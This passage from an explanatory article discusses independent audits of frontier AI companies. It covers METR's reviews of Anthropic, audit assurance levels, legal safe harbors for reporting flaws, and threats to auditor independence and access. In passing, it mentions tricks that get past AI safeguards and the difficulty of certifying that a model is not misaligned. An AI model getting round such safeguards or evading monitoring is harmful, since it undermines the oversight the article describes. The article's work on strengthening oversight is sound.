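- Level 2 gives auditors more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at more of the organization. They want the leading companies to reach it soon.
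- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

So even a level 2 audit would not rule out a determined lie. It would still improve on METR's October review, which relied entirely on a document Anthropic wrote.

Audits also go out of date. A company may change a model or its safeguards within days of an auditor's visit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, depended on the models' limited abilities, so it should expire when a more capable model arrives.

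There is some evidence that testing with privileged access leads to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that US government testers had found two new security holes in its ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day. British government testers sent it reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of those reports also led to fixes. OpenAI gave up little to make these repairs, so they don't show that a company would delay a profitable model because an auditor told it to.

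Cotra doubts that AI companies are ready for audits. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, and she thinks the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do. An auditor can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised or protected its models from theft. Investigation suits misalignment better, because nobody can yet certify that a model isn't misaligned, and a certificate that appeared to do so might leave the public worse informed than no certificate would.

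Three of METR's staff are among the proposal's many authors, and METR would probably get more work if companies adopted it. But the proposal also calls for a public body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

### Legal protection for people who report flaws

Most researchers will never work on site at Anthropic. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposes a way for them to report flaws in AI systems. It notes that software security has well-developed ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, while AI has very few.

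Their plan has three parts. Researchers would follow agreed rules and submit flaws on a standard form, which would help companies reproduce a problem and judge how urgent it is. Companies would run disclosure programs covering many kinds of flaws and give researchers a legal safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Finally, someone would pass each report on to everyone it might affect. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

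A safe harbor would protect critics like Paul Brookes, whose blog closed after legal threats. Unlike a typical bounty, it would also let researchers choose which products to examine. But they would mostly find faults that people can trigger by using a product. They still couldn't read an unpublished test or learn how well a company monitors its internal models. A standard form also wouldn't oblige the company to fix anything, although a journalist or a court could use a dated record of an ignored report.

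### Independence and access

The sharpest attack on METR's role came from the blogger SE Gyges a month before the October review. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works alongside some AI company staff in Constellation, the shared office that Redwood ran. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would normally disqualify someone from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

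METR's reviews are a partial answer. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have called the company's report "far from adequate", or told the public that its monitoring looked worse from the inside. But in May, October and November, METR criticized the evidence and then agreed that the risk was low or very low. The risk may have been low each time. Still, harsh criticism of a company's methods does it much less harm than a finding that its models are too dangerous to release, and METR hasn't yet had to decide whether to publish such a finding about Anthropic.

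The complaint about staffing is harder to answer. Six people can read only a small fraction of a company's hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they have to choose where to look, and they may depend on the company's staff for advice about where to start.

Money is the most familiar threat to independence. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please companies that might hire it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

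Under those rules, even an evaluator that takes no money would still need the company's permission for its next review, and METR has now built much of its work on such permission. Access probably matters more than fees to a nonprofit whose reputation rests on seeing what others can't. A public commitment somewhat weakens the threat of losing access, because outsiders would notice if Anthropic ended METR's access after a bad review, whereas a company could quietly end an arrangement it had never announced.

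Confidentiality protects companies from embarrassment, but they also have legitimate reasons for it, such as the risk that attackers will steal their information from an evaluator. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that holds secrets from several competing companies is an attractive target, so companies will reasonably limit what information leaves their premises.

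METR's right to disclose that redactions affected its conclusions is a sensible compromise, since it doesn't require the company to reveal any secrets. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone with the power to act would then know what the public version left out, and the company would have less to gain from redacting a passage merely because it was embarrassing.

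The biggest weakness of voluntary access is that it covers only the companies that volunteer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote each company a private report and then let the company approve which private evidence METR could publish. METR (2026) later said that the deeper access had let it put limits on the risk without some of its earlier caveats.

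Those four companies also got the four highest grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all got an F, did not take part. As with the psychologists who let ERROR check their papers, an organization has less reason to agree the more it has to hide. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits in their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for AI used in health and defense. A company that refused an audit could then lose a contract, which might persuade some that care little about a bad grade.
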